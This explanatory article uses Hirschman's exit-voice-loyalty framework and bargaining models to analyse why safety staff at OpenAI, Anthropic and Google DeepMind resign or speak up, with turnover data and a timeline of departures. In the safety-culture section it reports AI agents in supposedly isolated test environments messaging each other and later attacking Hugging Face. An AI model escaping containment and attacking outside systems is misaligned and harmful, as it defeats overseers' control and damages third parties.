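# Leaving or speaking up: safety-minded staff and the safety culture of AI companies

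## AI company safety staff, and the terms exit, voice and loyalty

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three employ people who think such models could cause a catastrophe, and some of those people come to believe that their own employer is taking unacceptable risks. They can resign, object from inside, do both, or keep working and say nothing. A resignation may remove the person who would have caught the next mistake, but it may also be the only way outsiders hear of a problem. Its effect depends largely on what job the person did, whether they gave a reason for leaving, and what the company does with warnings from the people who stay.

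### What safety staff do

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to a Verge article of that title, which drew on 2026 court testimony by Zico Kolter. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. The safety groups he listed do quite different kinds of work.

One kind of safety work is testing for dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI calls preparedness. Staff write a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI system to do great harm, or how the system could do it unprompted. They then test whether the system can carry out the steps and compare the results with thresholds the company set beforehand. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in late 2025, the duties included all of this, as well as deciding when a system needs more safeguards or a restricted release.

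Alignment researchers try to get models to do what people intend, and check whether they do. Safeguards staff build protections around a model, such as filters and monitoring. OpenAI (2025) describes platform safety teams that write the usage rules, watch how the public uses its models, act against violations and pass what they learn to the researchers. A model policy team writes the document that sets out how the models should behave. A few senior people advise on whether a model is ready for release.

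The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI denies this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risks.

Most safety staff contribute to an internal check without holding a veto. An internal check is any person, team or procedure inside a company that can delay, change or stop a risky decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee has four members and can halt a release. Kolter testified that it had twice formally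 requested a delay, and that its questions and requests for data had held up models many other times. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, includes his testimony in a report but doubts that part-time directors with no known staff of their own can supervise the company properly. Such directors rely heavily on what employees tell them.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risk, gives one employee a formal say. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions on training and release. This officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose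 much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must explicitly approve it.

A tester with no veto can still delay a model. OpenAI now requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Such a review needs evidence, and if the people who run the tests report that it is missing or bad, leadership has to either wait or override them.

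Here, "safety-minded staff" means employees in any role who give weight to severe AI risks, including some who build the models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years researching how to train AI models. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, most of whom had no connection with a safety team. The typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Counting only departures from safety teams will therefore miss some people who leave over safety. Losing them also affects a company differently from losing safety team members, because someone who trains models may have no role in the release procedure but may know better than anyone how a model came to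 behave as it does.

### Exit, voice, loyalty and silence

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. Exit means leaving, with or without a stated reason. Voice means trying to change the organisation's conduct by objecting, reporting, arguing or organising.

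One of his examples is a public school whose quality declines. Some parents move their children to a private school, which is exit. Others stay and complain to the head teacher or press the school board for changes, which is voice. Exit solves the problem for families that can afford it, but it shows the school only that something is wrong, while parents who complain can say what. The school also has little financial reason to respond to departures, and the parents who care most about quality tend to leave first. This last pattern is called selective attrition, which means that people with a given view or trait leave at a higher rate than their colleagues.

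Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit. In Hirschman's account, loyal members stay when they could leave, and use the time to push for improvement. But some people stay only because leaving would cost them money. An employee of an AI company may stay because she believes in its mission and wants to hold it to that mission. Her colleague may be waiting for his promised shares to vest, which means they become his on a set schedule. Both delay their exit, but only the first has an obvious motive to speak up. The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1974 that loyalty was an "ad hoc equation-filler", a term that Hirschman could stretch to explain almost any outcome. Some later writers stretched it further by calling everyone who stays and does nothing loyal. Silence is the better word for staying without objecting, since a silent employee may feel no attachment at all.

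Leaving an organisation also doesn't always protect people from the harm it causes. Parents who take their child out of a bad public school still live in a town where that school educates most of the children. Hirschman used the term "public evil" for a harm that people bear whether or not they belong to the organisation causing it. Extinction would be an extreme case. An engineer who quits an AI company because its models might kill everyone is in as much danger as before, and so still has a reason to care what the company does.

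### Leaving and speaking as separate choices

Hirschman often wrote as though people had to choose between exit and voice. Barry objected that they make two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, and can combine them in any of four ways. There are examples of all four at AI companies.

Coxon spoke up as he left, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. This is a public resignation, in which someone leaves and publicly gives objections to the employer's conduct as the reason. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed and spoke up. In reply to Coxon, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026, and TNW attributes no public objection to him. He may have had ordinary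 reasons for leaving or have raised concerns in private. The fourth combination is staying and keeping quiet, and no one is named as an example because people who keep quiet don't make their concerns public. Coxon was referring to this choice when he asked researchers, in words quoted by Nolan, whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'".

Voice inside a company is mostly invisible to outsiders, so an employee who looks silent may be arguing in every meeting. A quiet departure is also hard to interpret, because the person may have no complaint or may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company.

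What people say when they leave a company is easier to interpret if leaving cost them money. Economists call an act a costly signal if someone without the claimed belief would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to suspect him of talking up the company's value. His departure is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because he also said that he had not seen the company compromise safety and that he feared what competition would lead it to do later.

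### Safety culture and how to observe it

Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people in a company notice risks, report them and act on them. People can notice and report a risk but fail to act on it, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. In May a team there noticed that AI agents in supposedly isolated test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". In July the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

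One can count or ask about a few aspects of a company's safety culture, and the companies publish some of this information, but no single number measures the culture as a whole.

The number of reports that staff make is the simplest measure, but it is ambiguous, because few reports may mean few problems or a frightened workforce. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously and promises its board a quarterly update on such reports, whether or not an investigation confirms them. The public has no right to these updates. If Anthropic confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell everyone else. In January 2026 OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers ordinary misconduct as well as AI safety concerns that colleagues have failed to settle through discussion. A published policy shows outsiders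 which channels exist, but not how often anyone uses them.

How a company handles a report matters more than the report's existence, but there is less evidence about how reports are handled. Anthropic undertakes to investigate each report and record its findings, and to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. That review does not assess whether the outcomes were good. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed some of its own lapses. It had finished one round of model tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These faults are small, but publishing them suggests that the company at least has a habit of looking for them.

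Delayed decisions are the most visible sign. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the pace of the company's work to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model might be critically dangerous in cyber operations. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. A pause shows that some check worked on that occasion, but not that a worried employee prompted it. EconoTimes reported that automated monitors caught the problem behind the September pause. A lawsuit revealed the two delays that Kolter's committee requested, but not their dates or reasons, so the published record of delays probably has gaps.

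Anonymous staff surveys would come closest to measuring safety culture, by asking whether people feel able to report a danger and whether they expect anyone to act on it. No such survey from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind appears to be public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a November 2026 programme that brings four outside research organisations into the company, under protocols that provide for discussions with employees. The programme may partly substitute for a survey.

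Outsiders can also compare companies' written promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores measure the documents, so a company with an excellent framework could still have staff who are afraid to use it. That is why staff behaviour, including departures, attracts so much attention.

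### Timeline

- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returns; three directors focused on AI safety lose their seats, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- **May 2024:** Jan Leike resigns as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company dissolves.
- **June 2024:** Current and former AI company staff publish an open letter asking for freedom to criticise their employers, as The Verge reported.
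- **12 January 2026:** OpenAI publishes its policy for staff who raise concerns.
- **9 February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigns with a public letter.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack; more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies call for tools to slow automated AI development.
- **8 September 2026:** Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic, by the dating of Huamani (2026); Nolan puts it a day earlier.
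- **16 November 2026:** OpenAI announces the first outside assessors to work inside the company.

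## How the option to leave strengthens or weakens objections from inside

An employee who could easily find another job has less reason to argue with her employer, because she can solve her own problem by leaving. But if she does argue, the employer has more reason to listen, because it could lose her. Hirschman (1970) described both effects in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* without settling which is stronger. Political scientists have since built mathematical models that show when each effect is stronger, though the models omit some factors that matter a good deal at AI companies.

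### Why the most committed members leave first

Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which were losing freight to lorries in the 1960s. The competition didn't make the railways improve, though economists would normally expect it to. Managers could draw on public money, so lost revenue didn't worry them much, and the shippers who cared most about fast, reliable service were the first to switch. The customers who stayed were the least likely to complain. In Hirschman's words, losing the most quality-conscious customers had "fatally weakened" voice.

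His fourth chapter explains why this should happen often. When a product's price rises, the first buyers to leave are those who barely thought it worth the old price, and they would never have tried to save it. When quality falls, the first to leave can instead be the buyers who value the product most, because they notice the decline soonest, mind it most, and will pay extra for something better. So the people with the strongest motive to complain also have the strongest motive to leave.

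This only holds if members have somewhere better to go. If the alternatives are all worse, the quality-conscious members stay longest and complain. A safety-minded researcher who thinks a rival company is more careful may leave early. A researcher at that rival who believes it is the most careful company in the industry may stay even as it declines a lot, because every other AI job looks worse to her.

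### Loyalty and the threat to leave

Loyalty keeps some of these people from leaving as soon. In his seventh chapter, Hirschman drew a diagram that follows one member as her disagreement with the organisation grows. At first she objects mildly. When she reaches the point at which someone with no attachment would leave, she stays unhappily and objects harder. If things keep getting worse, she threatens to leave, which makes her objections more effective, and eventually she goes. Her loyalty gives the organisation more time to hear from the sort of person it would otherwise have lost.

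A threat to leave works only if the employee might carry it out. If she would never leave, her managers know they can ignore her objections without losing her. Hirschman concluded that voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy or attractive. A respected researcher doesn't have to state the threat, because a manager who knows she has other offers will think about them when she complains.

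### When leaving does not end the harm

Leaving often solves the problem for the person who leaves, as the argument so far has assumed. Hirschman wrote that Europeans who emigrated to America soon "couldn't care less" about the communities they had left. But he made an exception for public evils, which people still suffer from after they leave.

Steven Adler, a researcher who left OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him, and that he wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family or need his retirement savings (Fortune, 2025). He also thought that even a company that wanted to be careful would face rivals who cut corners, and that this pushed everyone to speed up. If he was right, moving to a more careful employer would not have made him much safer.

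Hirschman argued that in such cases "the worse it gets the less can I afford to leave" can be sound reasoning. Decline is normally a reason to leave, but with a public evil, further decline increases the harm that a member will suffer even after leaving. A member who can restrain the organisation therefore has more to lose by leaving. This reasoning holds only if she has some influence. If she is one of several thousand employees and the company would behave the same without her, staying does nothing to reduce the harm, which she will suffer wherever she works.

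A safety-minded employee has a stake in the company's conduct whether she stays or leaves, so her choice is between objecting from inside and objecting from outside, which might mean resigning publicly and then campaigning. If she stays, she sees evidence that outsiders lack and may be able to delay a decision. After leaving, she can talk to journalists and legislators if her contract allows it, and she no longer contributes to the work she fears. Which is better depends on her job and on whether anyone outside would listen.

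Hirschman warned that the same reasoning excuses opportunism. Someone who stays for the salary can say he is staying to prevent a disaster, and he may well believe it. The excuse also becomes more convincing as the employer gets worse, so it never gives him a reason to leave. Leaders can reinforce it by treating an internal critic as the official dissenter, whose objections people expect but don't act on. An employee who says she is staying to limit the damage should be able to name something that went differently because she was there. If she can't after a few years, the argument probably doesn't apply to her.

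### A bargaining model of exit and voice

Hirschman gave no formula for how these effects add up. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, supplied one using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. He wrote about citizens and state leaders but meant the model to cover any organisation whose members can leave. In an AI company, those members are the staff.

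Staff and leaders disagree about a policy, x, which can take any value from 0 to 1. At an AI company, staff may want certain safety testing done before a release, and x could be the share of it that the company does. Staff get a payoff of x and leaders get 1 − x. If the staff leave, they get qC, the value of their alternatives, and the leaders get qL, the value of carrying on without them. Gehlbach assumes that qC and qL add up to less than 1, so there is some policy that both sides prefer to a walkout.

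Staff first decide whether to organise. Organising lowers their payoff by w, which covers time, effort and any risk to their careers. If they don't organise, the leaders make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The leaders need only match what staff would get by leaving, so they set x equal to qC.

If the staff do organise, the two sides bargain over the surplus, 1 − qC − qL, which is the value that would disappear if the staff left. Gehlbach assumes an equal split. Staff then receive what they could have had by leaving, plus half the surplus:

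x = qC + (1 − qC − qL)/2 = (1 + qC − qL)/2

Compared with accepting the leaders' offer, organising gains the staff half the surplus. They will organise only if that is more than it costs:

w < (1 − qC − qL)/2

The table works through three cases, each with an organising cost of 0.15.

| Position of the staff | qC | qL | Half the surplus | Do they organise? | Policy x | Staff payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
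| Evenly matched with leaders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Good jobs elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.10 | No | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Easy to replace | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | No | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Evenly matched staff organise because they gain 0.20 for a cost of 0.15. They move the policy from 0.3 to 0.5.

Staff who could get good jobs elsewhere get the same policy of 0.5 without saying anything, because leaders have to offer that much to keep them. They could raise the policy to 0.6 by organising, but the burden of doing so would leave them with 0.45, less than the 0.5 they get by keeping quiet.

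Staff who are easy to replace also keep quiet, and they do badly. Their leaders would lose so little from a walkout that bargaining would raise x only to 0.4, which is worth 0.25 to the staff after costs. The staff are therefore better off accepting 0.3, which leaves the leaders with 0.7.

So being easy to replace is the worst of the three positions. Both a good outside offer and being easy to replace make staff less likely to organise, but only the outside offer forces leaders to treat them better. Both groups are silent, so an outsider can't tell them apart by listening for complaints and has to look at the company's policy.

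Gehlbach gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where many workers quietly accepted long wage delays. The delays were concentrated at employers that dominated the local job market. These firms had little to fear from workers leaving, so workers could expect little from bargaining and had less reason to organise.

Some AI researchers are in almost the opposite position. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group who can choose among companies and are hard to keep even with huge salaries and large amounts of computing power. Their employers would badly miss them. A safety tester might have equally good offers but much less influence if leaders think they could replace her in a month or release the model without the test.

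AI may also make some staff easier to replace. According to an article from Harvard on AI in the workplace, companies can train AI on records of what workers know. If several workers have similar knowledge, each one who sells it strengthens the firm's position against the others. The article's proposed remedy is joint bargaining. In Gehlbach's terms, such AI raises qL for everyone who has that knowledge, including those who refused to sell it.

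### Loyalty as an exit tax or a voice subsidy

Gehlbach also used the model to clarify the old argument about loyalty. Loyalty that makes leaving more painful is an "exit tax" and reduces qC, while loyalty that makes people more willing to work for change is a "voice subsidy" and reduces w. Unvested shares have the same effect as an exit tax.

Suppose an exit tax of 0.2 falls on the staff who have good jobs elsewhere, reducing their qC from 0.5 to 0.3. They are now evenly matched with their leaders, and they organise. That fits Hirschman's claim that loyalty encourages voice. But they win a policy of 0.5, which they had before the tax, and now they give up 0.15 to get it. A tax of 0.05 is too small to make them organise and only lets the leaders cut their offer to 0.45.

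People outside the company might see this differently from the staff, because they care about the policy and don't bear the burden of organising. If the tax reduces qC to 0.39, staff have just enough reason to organise, and they raise x to about 0.55. The staff are worse off than before the tax, but the policy is closer to what they wanted. A heavier tax undoes this gain. When qC is 0.1, staff still organise but get an x of only 0.4. Making it harder to leave can therefore help the public up to a point, while hurting the staff. Beyond that point, it mostly helps the leaders.

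A voice subsidy has fewer drawbacks. If it cuts the cost of organising from 0.15 to 0.05, staff who are easy to replace will organise, raising x from 0.3 to 0.4 and keeping 0.35 after costs. If it cuts the cost only to 0.12, they still won't organise, because they would gain only 0.10, half their surplus. Mild encouragement to speak up may therefore achieve nothing where staff expect to win very little.

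Gehlbach suggests telling the two kinds of loyalty apart by what members get from their leaders. Loyalty is probably an exit tax when leaders treat loyal members badly, and more likely a subsidy when it shows up only as more voice. This is a rough guide, since a company could treat its staff badly for other reasons.

In the model, leaders also have a reason to raise w, because they always do better when staff don't organise. It is less clear whether they should make leaving harder. Suppose staff could get good jobs elsewhere and qC is 0.5. If leaders reduce qC to 0.45, their own share rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If they reduce it to 0.39, staff organise and the leaders' share falls to about 0.45. Leaders who want to avoid organised objections may therefore prefer to keep leaving easy. Similarly, East Germany's government encouraged some of its loudest critics to emigrate to the West while keeping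 protest dangerous for everyone who stayed.

### Whether objections need a threat behind them

In Gehlbach's model, staff with poor alternatives are more likely to organise, but they win less when they do. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) presents a harsher model, in which voice achieves nothing unless the person using it could credibly leave and the other side depends on her.

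The game begins after a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. In a company, this could be a safety review that staff valued and leaders cut. The employee can leave, which is worth E to her. She can stay silent, which is worth 0. Or she can object, which lowers her payoff by c, and the leaders then restore the review or ignore her. If they ignore her, she decides again whether to leave. Keeping her is worth L to the leaders.

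Suppose leaving is worth 0.3 to her, objecting lowers her payoff by 0.2, and keeping her is worth 1.5 to the leaders. If they ignore her objection she will leave, since staying would be worth nothing to her. They would then keep the 1 they gained from cutting the review but lose the 1.5 from keeping her, so they restore the review, and she ends up with 0.8. If keeping her is worth only 0.8 to them, less than the 1 they gained, they would rather let her go. She knows this and leaves without objecting.

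Now suppose she has no acceptable alternative, and leaving is worth −0.1. The leaders know she will stay whatever they do, so they ignore her even if they value her highly. Objecting would change nothing and leave her worse off, so she stays silent. Clark and colleagues, among others, call this silence loyalty.

A very good outside offer can also prevent an objection that would have worked. If leaving is worth 0.9 to her and a successful objection is worth 0.8, she leaves, even though the leaders would have restored the review if she had asked. Clark and colleagues compare this to wealthy parents who abandon a public school they could have forced to improve. The same could easily happen with the AI researchers most in demand.

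In an extended version of the game, leaders first decide whether to take anything from members. They take nothing from those they depend on who could credibly leave, so the most powerful members never have to object. This makes influence hard to observe. A company might keep a safety review because it fears losing the engineers who want it, and there would be no complaint or resignation to show why.

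The political scientist Luis Medina argues that both models leave out how people come to organise. Both assume that a group can act together if its members would gain from it, but in practice people hold back, hoping that others will take the risk. Having no way to leave can make them more willing to act. Medina imagines a dictator who wonders whether he can safely raise water charges fivefold. Nobody can stop buying water, so many people who would otherwise have coped alone have a reason to join a protest, and each expects the others to join too. People who stay for years also build the friendships and trust that make organising easier.

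According to this objection, organisations respond most when leaving is either very easy, because members can threaten to go, or impossible, because members organise protests. In between, the option to leave is enough to stop members organising but not enough to worry leaders, who can ignore them. The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and examples, without measurements across the whole range.

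Many AI staff can change jobs easily, but none of them can escape a global catastrophe by doing so. Neither side of this debate considered people in both situations at once. Staff who think mainly about their careers will behave like people who can leave easily, while those who think mainly about the catastrophe have more reason to organise because they can't escape it. Which concern matters more probably varies from one employee to the next, even within one team.

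The critic also argues that voice carries information. Clark and colleagues assume leaders know what they are taking and want to keep it. But the chief executive of an AI company would also die in a catastrophe, and he may not know that a test has failed until somebody tells him. He could change his mind because of what he learns, without being threatened. Gehlbach accepts that his own model omits this, although he thinks some conflict between leaders and members must remain. If there were none, leaders could just ask members "How am I doing?", as Ed Koch did as mayor of New York.

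A threat to resign may add little when a safety employee reports a fault that nobody in charge knew about. But if leaders already know about the risk and have accepted it to keep up with a rival, the bargaining models apply much better, and she needs some leverage.

### How well the theory fits

Three decades after Hirschman's book, Dowding and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, called the results of research based on it "somewhat disappointing". They thought this was because the scheme is less simple than it looks, and researchers have to separate different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty before they can test how one affects another.

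Gehlbach's model assumes that leaders know exactly what staff would accept and that all staff want the same thing. Leaders therefore always offer just enough to keep everyone, and nobody leaves. People do leave AI companies, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong there.

Suppose a company has 100 staff who have not organised, and leaving is worth 0.3 to 95 of them and 0.5 to the other five. The company gets 0.3 for each person it loses. It has to set one policy for everyone, because it can't run a thorough safety review for some staff and a quick one for the rest. Offering 0.5 keeps everyone and gives the leaders 0.5 per person. Offering 0.3 loses the five but gives the leaders an average of 0.68 per person, so they will let the five go.

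If those five would have done most of the organising, speaking up is now harder for everyone else. Hirschman described the same problem with the Nigerian railways, but here the leaders may be pleased about it. Gehlbach notes that leaders might choose to lose the members most likely to complain.

The other weak assumption is that staff have full information. They don't know how many colleagues share their worries or how leaders will treat a critic. They can learn something about both from a few departures. East Germany is the best-studied example. Exit and voice had worked against each other there for four decades, but in 1989 both grew at once. Tens of thousands of people left through Hungary, and others protested at home.

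Clark and colleagues read this as support for their theory, because protest grew once people had a credible way out. The timing fits, but other things changed in the same year. The Soviet Union had not intervened against reform in Poland and Hungary, which made protest look less dangerous. Some East German leaders had also grown more worried about losing people. Gehlbach lists these explanations and points out that his model can't be used to choose between them. Also, most of the people who brought down the Berlin Wall had stayed in East Germany.

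Pfaff and Kim (2003), whose findings Gehlbach reports, compared migration and protest across East German counties and municipalities. More departures went with more protest where few people were leaving, but with less protest where many were. One reading is that the first people to leave show the rest that others share their discontent, while a mass exit removes people who would have protested. An AI safety team is far smaller than an East German county, so a handful of resignations could bring it to the point where further departures weaken internal objections.

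The clearest case of staff threatening to leave an AI company was about its leadership, not a safety demand. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 747 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the remaining directors to resign and Altman to return. According to the letter's text in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), Microsoft had assured employees that it had positions for all of them.

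The models suggest that this threat would work, because staff had good alternatives, signing a letter that almost everyone else was signing carried little risk, and a walkout would have left the board with 23 employees. It did work, and the board lost its three safety-focused directors. The option to leave gave more force to what most of the staff wanted, and on that occasion it weakened an internal check.

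If a few dozen safety staff had made the same threat and carried it out, the company would still have had more than 700 employees. To get a similar response, safety staff would need many of the people who build the models to sign too, or they would need to hold jobs that the company could neither fill quickly nor do without.

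## Which staff leave AI companies, and where they go

The pressure that safety-minded staff can put on an employer depends partly on how many of them remain. Hirschman's argument implies that they will tend to leave sooner than colleagues who worry less. Testing this would require departure rates for safety-minded staff and for everyone else at the same AI company over the same period. No frontier AI company appears to publish either rate. The available evidence consists of one former employee's count, some retention estimates based on online profiles, and many news stories about senior staff leaving.

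### Who counts as a leaver

A researcher comparing how often safety-minded staff and other staff leave would have to decide who is safety-minded before anyone leaves. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work in robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's negotiations with the Pentagon (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). A count of OpenAI's safety teams that February would have left her out. If the researcher added her afterwards because her resignation revealed her views, but counted quiet colleagues with the same views as ordinary staff, safety-minded people would look more likely to leave than they really are. The researcher could avoid this problem by surveying staff confidentially at the start of the year and checking who is still employed at the end.

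In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Jacob Hilton (2022), then an employee, estimated that about 100 of the company's researchers worked on capabilities (making models more powerful), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Researchers were around half the organisation. This estimate, from August 2022, is the closest thing to a starting count for OpenAI. Hilton had no survey data, but his impression was that a minority of all staff had joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI, that many more had joined to reduce risk of some kind, and that some had come to care about existential risk only after they arrived. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of the post's claims no longer held.

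A company can also break up a safety team without anyone resigning. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. When the company divided up its preparedness work that July, TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed on to study AI that improves itself. A departure rate would count all these people as having stayed, even if the company lost an internal check when they moved.

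In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner disputed this account and said that a memo he had sent to the board about weak security was part of the reason. Whatever the reason, he didn't choose to leave, so his departure isn't evidence of whether worried staff prefer leaving to staying.

Some departures are hard to classify. Johannes Heidecke left in July 2026 as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice-president, Mia Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in under two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. It isn't clear whether Heidecke resigned over the new structure or lost his role because of it.

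### Ordinary turnover at AI companies

A high departure rate among safety staff means little if other staff are leaving at a similar rate. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, estimated how many recruits were still at each company two years after joining. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

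| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Equivalent yearly departure rate | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) | not given |

The third column assumes that the same fraction leaves each year. At OpenAI, losing 18% a year leaves 67% after two years. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) put yearly attrition at about 9% among engineers at twelve large technology companies.

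A company can improve its ratio of hires to departures by hiring faster while just as many people leave, so these figures are easy to misread. At OpenAI's growth rate of 97% a year and 5.7 hires per departure, a company would lose about 21 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year. At Anthropic's rates, it would lose about 7. These estimates are rough because Zeki's growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone, but they are consistent with SignalFire's finding that OpenAI loses people faster than Anthropic does.

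Both firms rely on public information that people may enter late or wrongly, and neither separates safety staff from other employees. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and young for anyone to assess their retention well.

Many of the reasons for moving have nothing to do with safety. DeepMind staff told Nolan about cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, and frustration at having to build products for Google when they had joined a research lab. Axios adds that top researchers want computing power and a say in what gets built. A safety researcher who leaves DeepMind may do so for any of these reasons.

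### Kokotajlo's count of OpenAI's safety staff

The best evidence that safety-minded staff leave disproportionately comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. That August he said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety (keeping a future artificial general intelligence from causing a catastrophe) and that only about 16 remained. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described the losses as steady over the year and uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up".

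If Kokotajlo was right, about 14 of 30 had left, or 47%. At SignalFire's general rate for OpenAI, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a full year and about four in eight months. Even if he had overlooked ten people who stayed, the loss would be 14 of 40, or 35%, almost double the general rate for a full year.

There are stronger reasons to doubt Kokotajlo's figure than his arithmetic. He was a critic of OpenAI, had left several months before he gave the figure, and decided himself who counted as AGI safety staff. Both leaders of the superalignment team resigned during the period he covered, and the team was closed, so it was probably that group's worst period of the decade. People who follow a departing boss also aren't deciding independently. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone's motives. Besides the two superalignment leaders, Goldman names eight people who left, including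 the co-founder John Schulman, and any of them might have had a better offer. OpenAI said only that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about risk was crucial.

Still, chance or loose definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 18% and 47%. AGI safety staff very likely left OpenAI at a higher rate than their colleagues in 2024. Nobody has made a similar count for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or for the worried engineers outside the safety teams.

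### The departures of 2026

At least five people who had led safety or related work left OpenAI between July and September 2026, including Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists three more: Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, who had run mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. David Robinson, who led the team for transparency about safety systems, resigned in late September, according to media reports relayed in Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026).

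The five reported departures in three months aren't enough to establish a repeat of 2024, though it looks like one. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI had about 200 safety staff. At the company's ordinary rate of departures, a group that size would lose about ten people in three months, so five would not be unusual. The true total is presumably higher, because journalists seldom report when a junior tester leaves. Among leaders alone, five departures in three months is a lot.

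But other leaders were leaving too. Twelve executives had left that year by mid-August, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, according to a Business Insider count cited by TNW. They included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. One person familiar with the changes told Axios that they were an overdue removal of weak leaders. If commercial and safety leaders were leaving at similar rates, the company's turnover problem was not specific to safety.

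The leavers' own explanations don't settle why they left. Achiam told staff that no single incident had prompted him to go and that he would keep working on safe AI outside the major labs, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a Wired report. Bakalar declined to comment for the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026).

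### How hiring dilutes safety-minded staff

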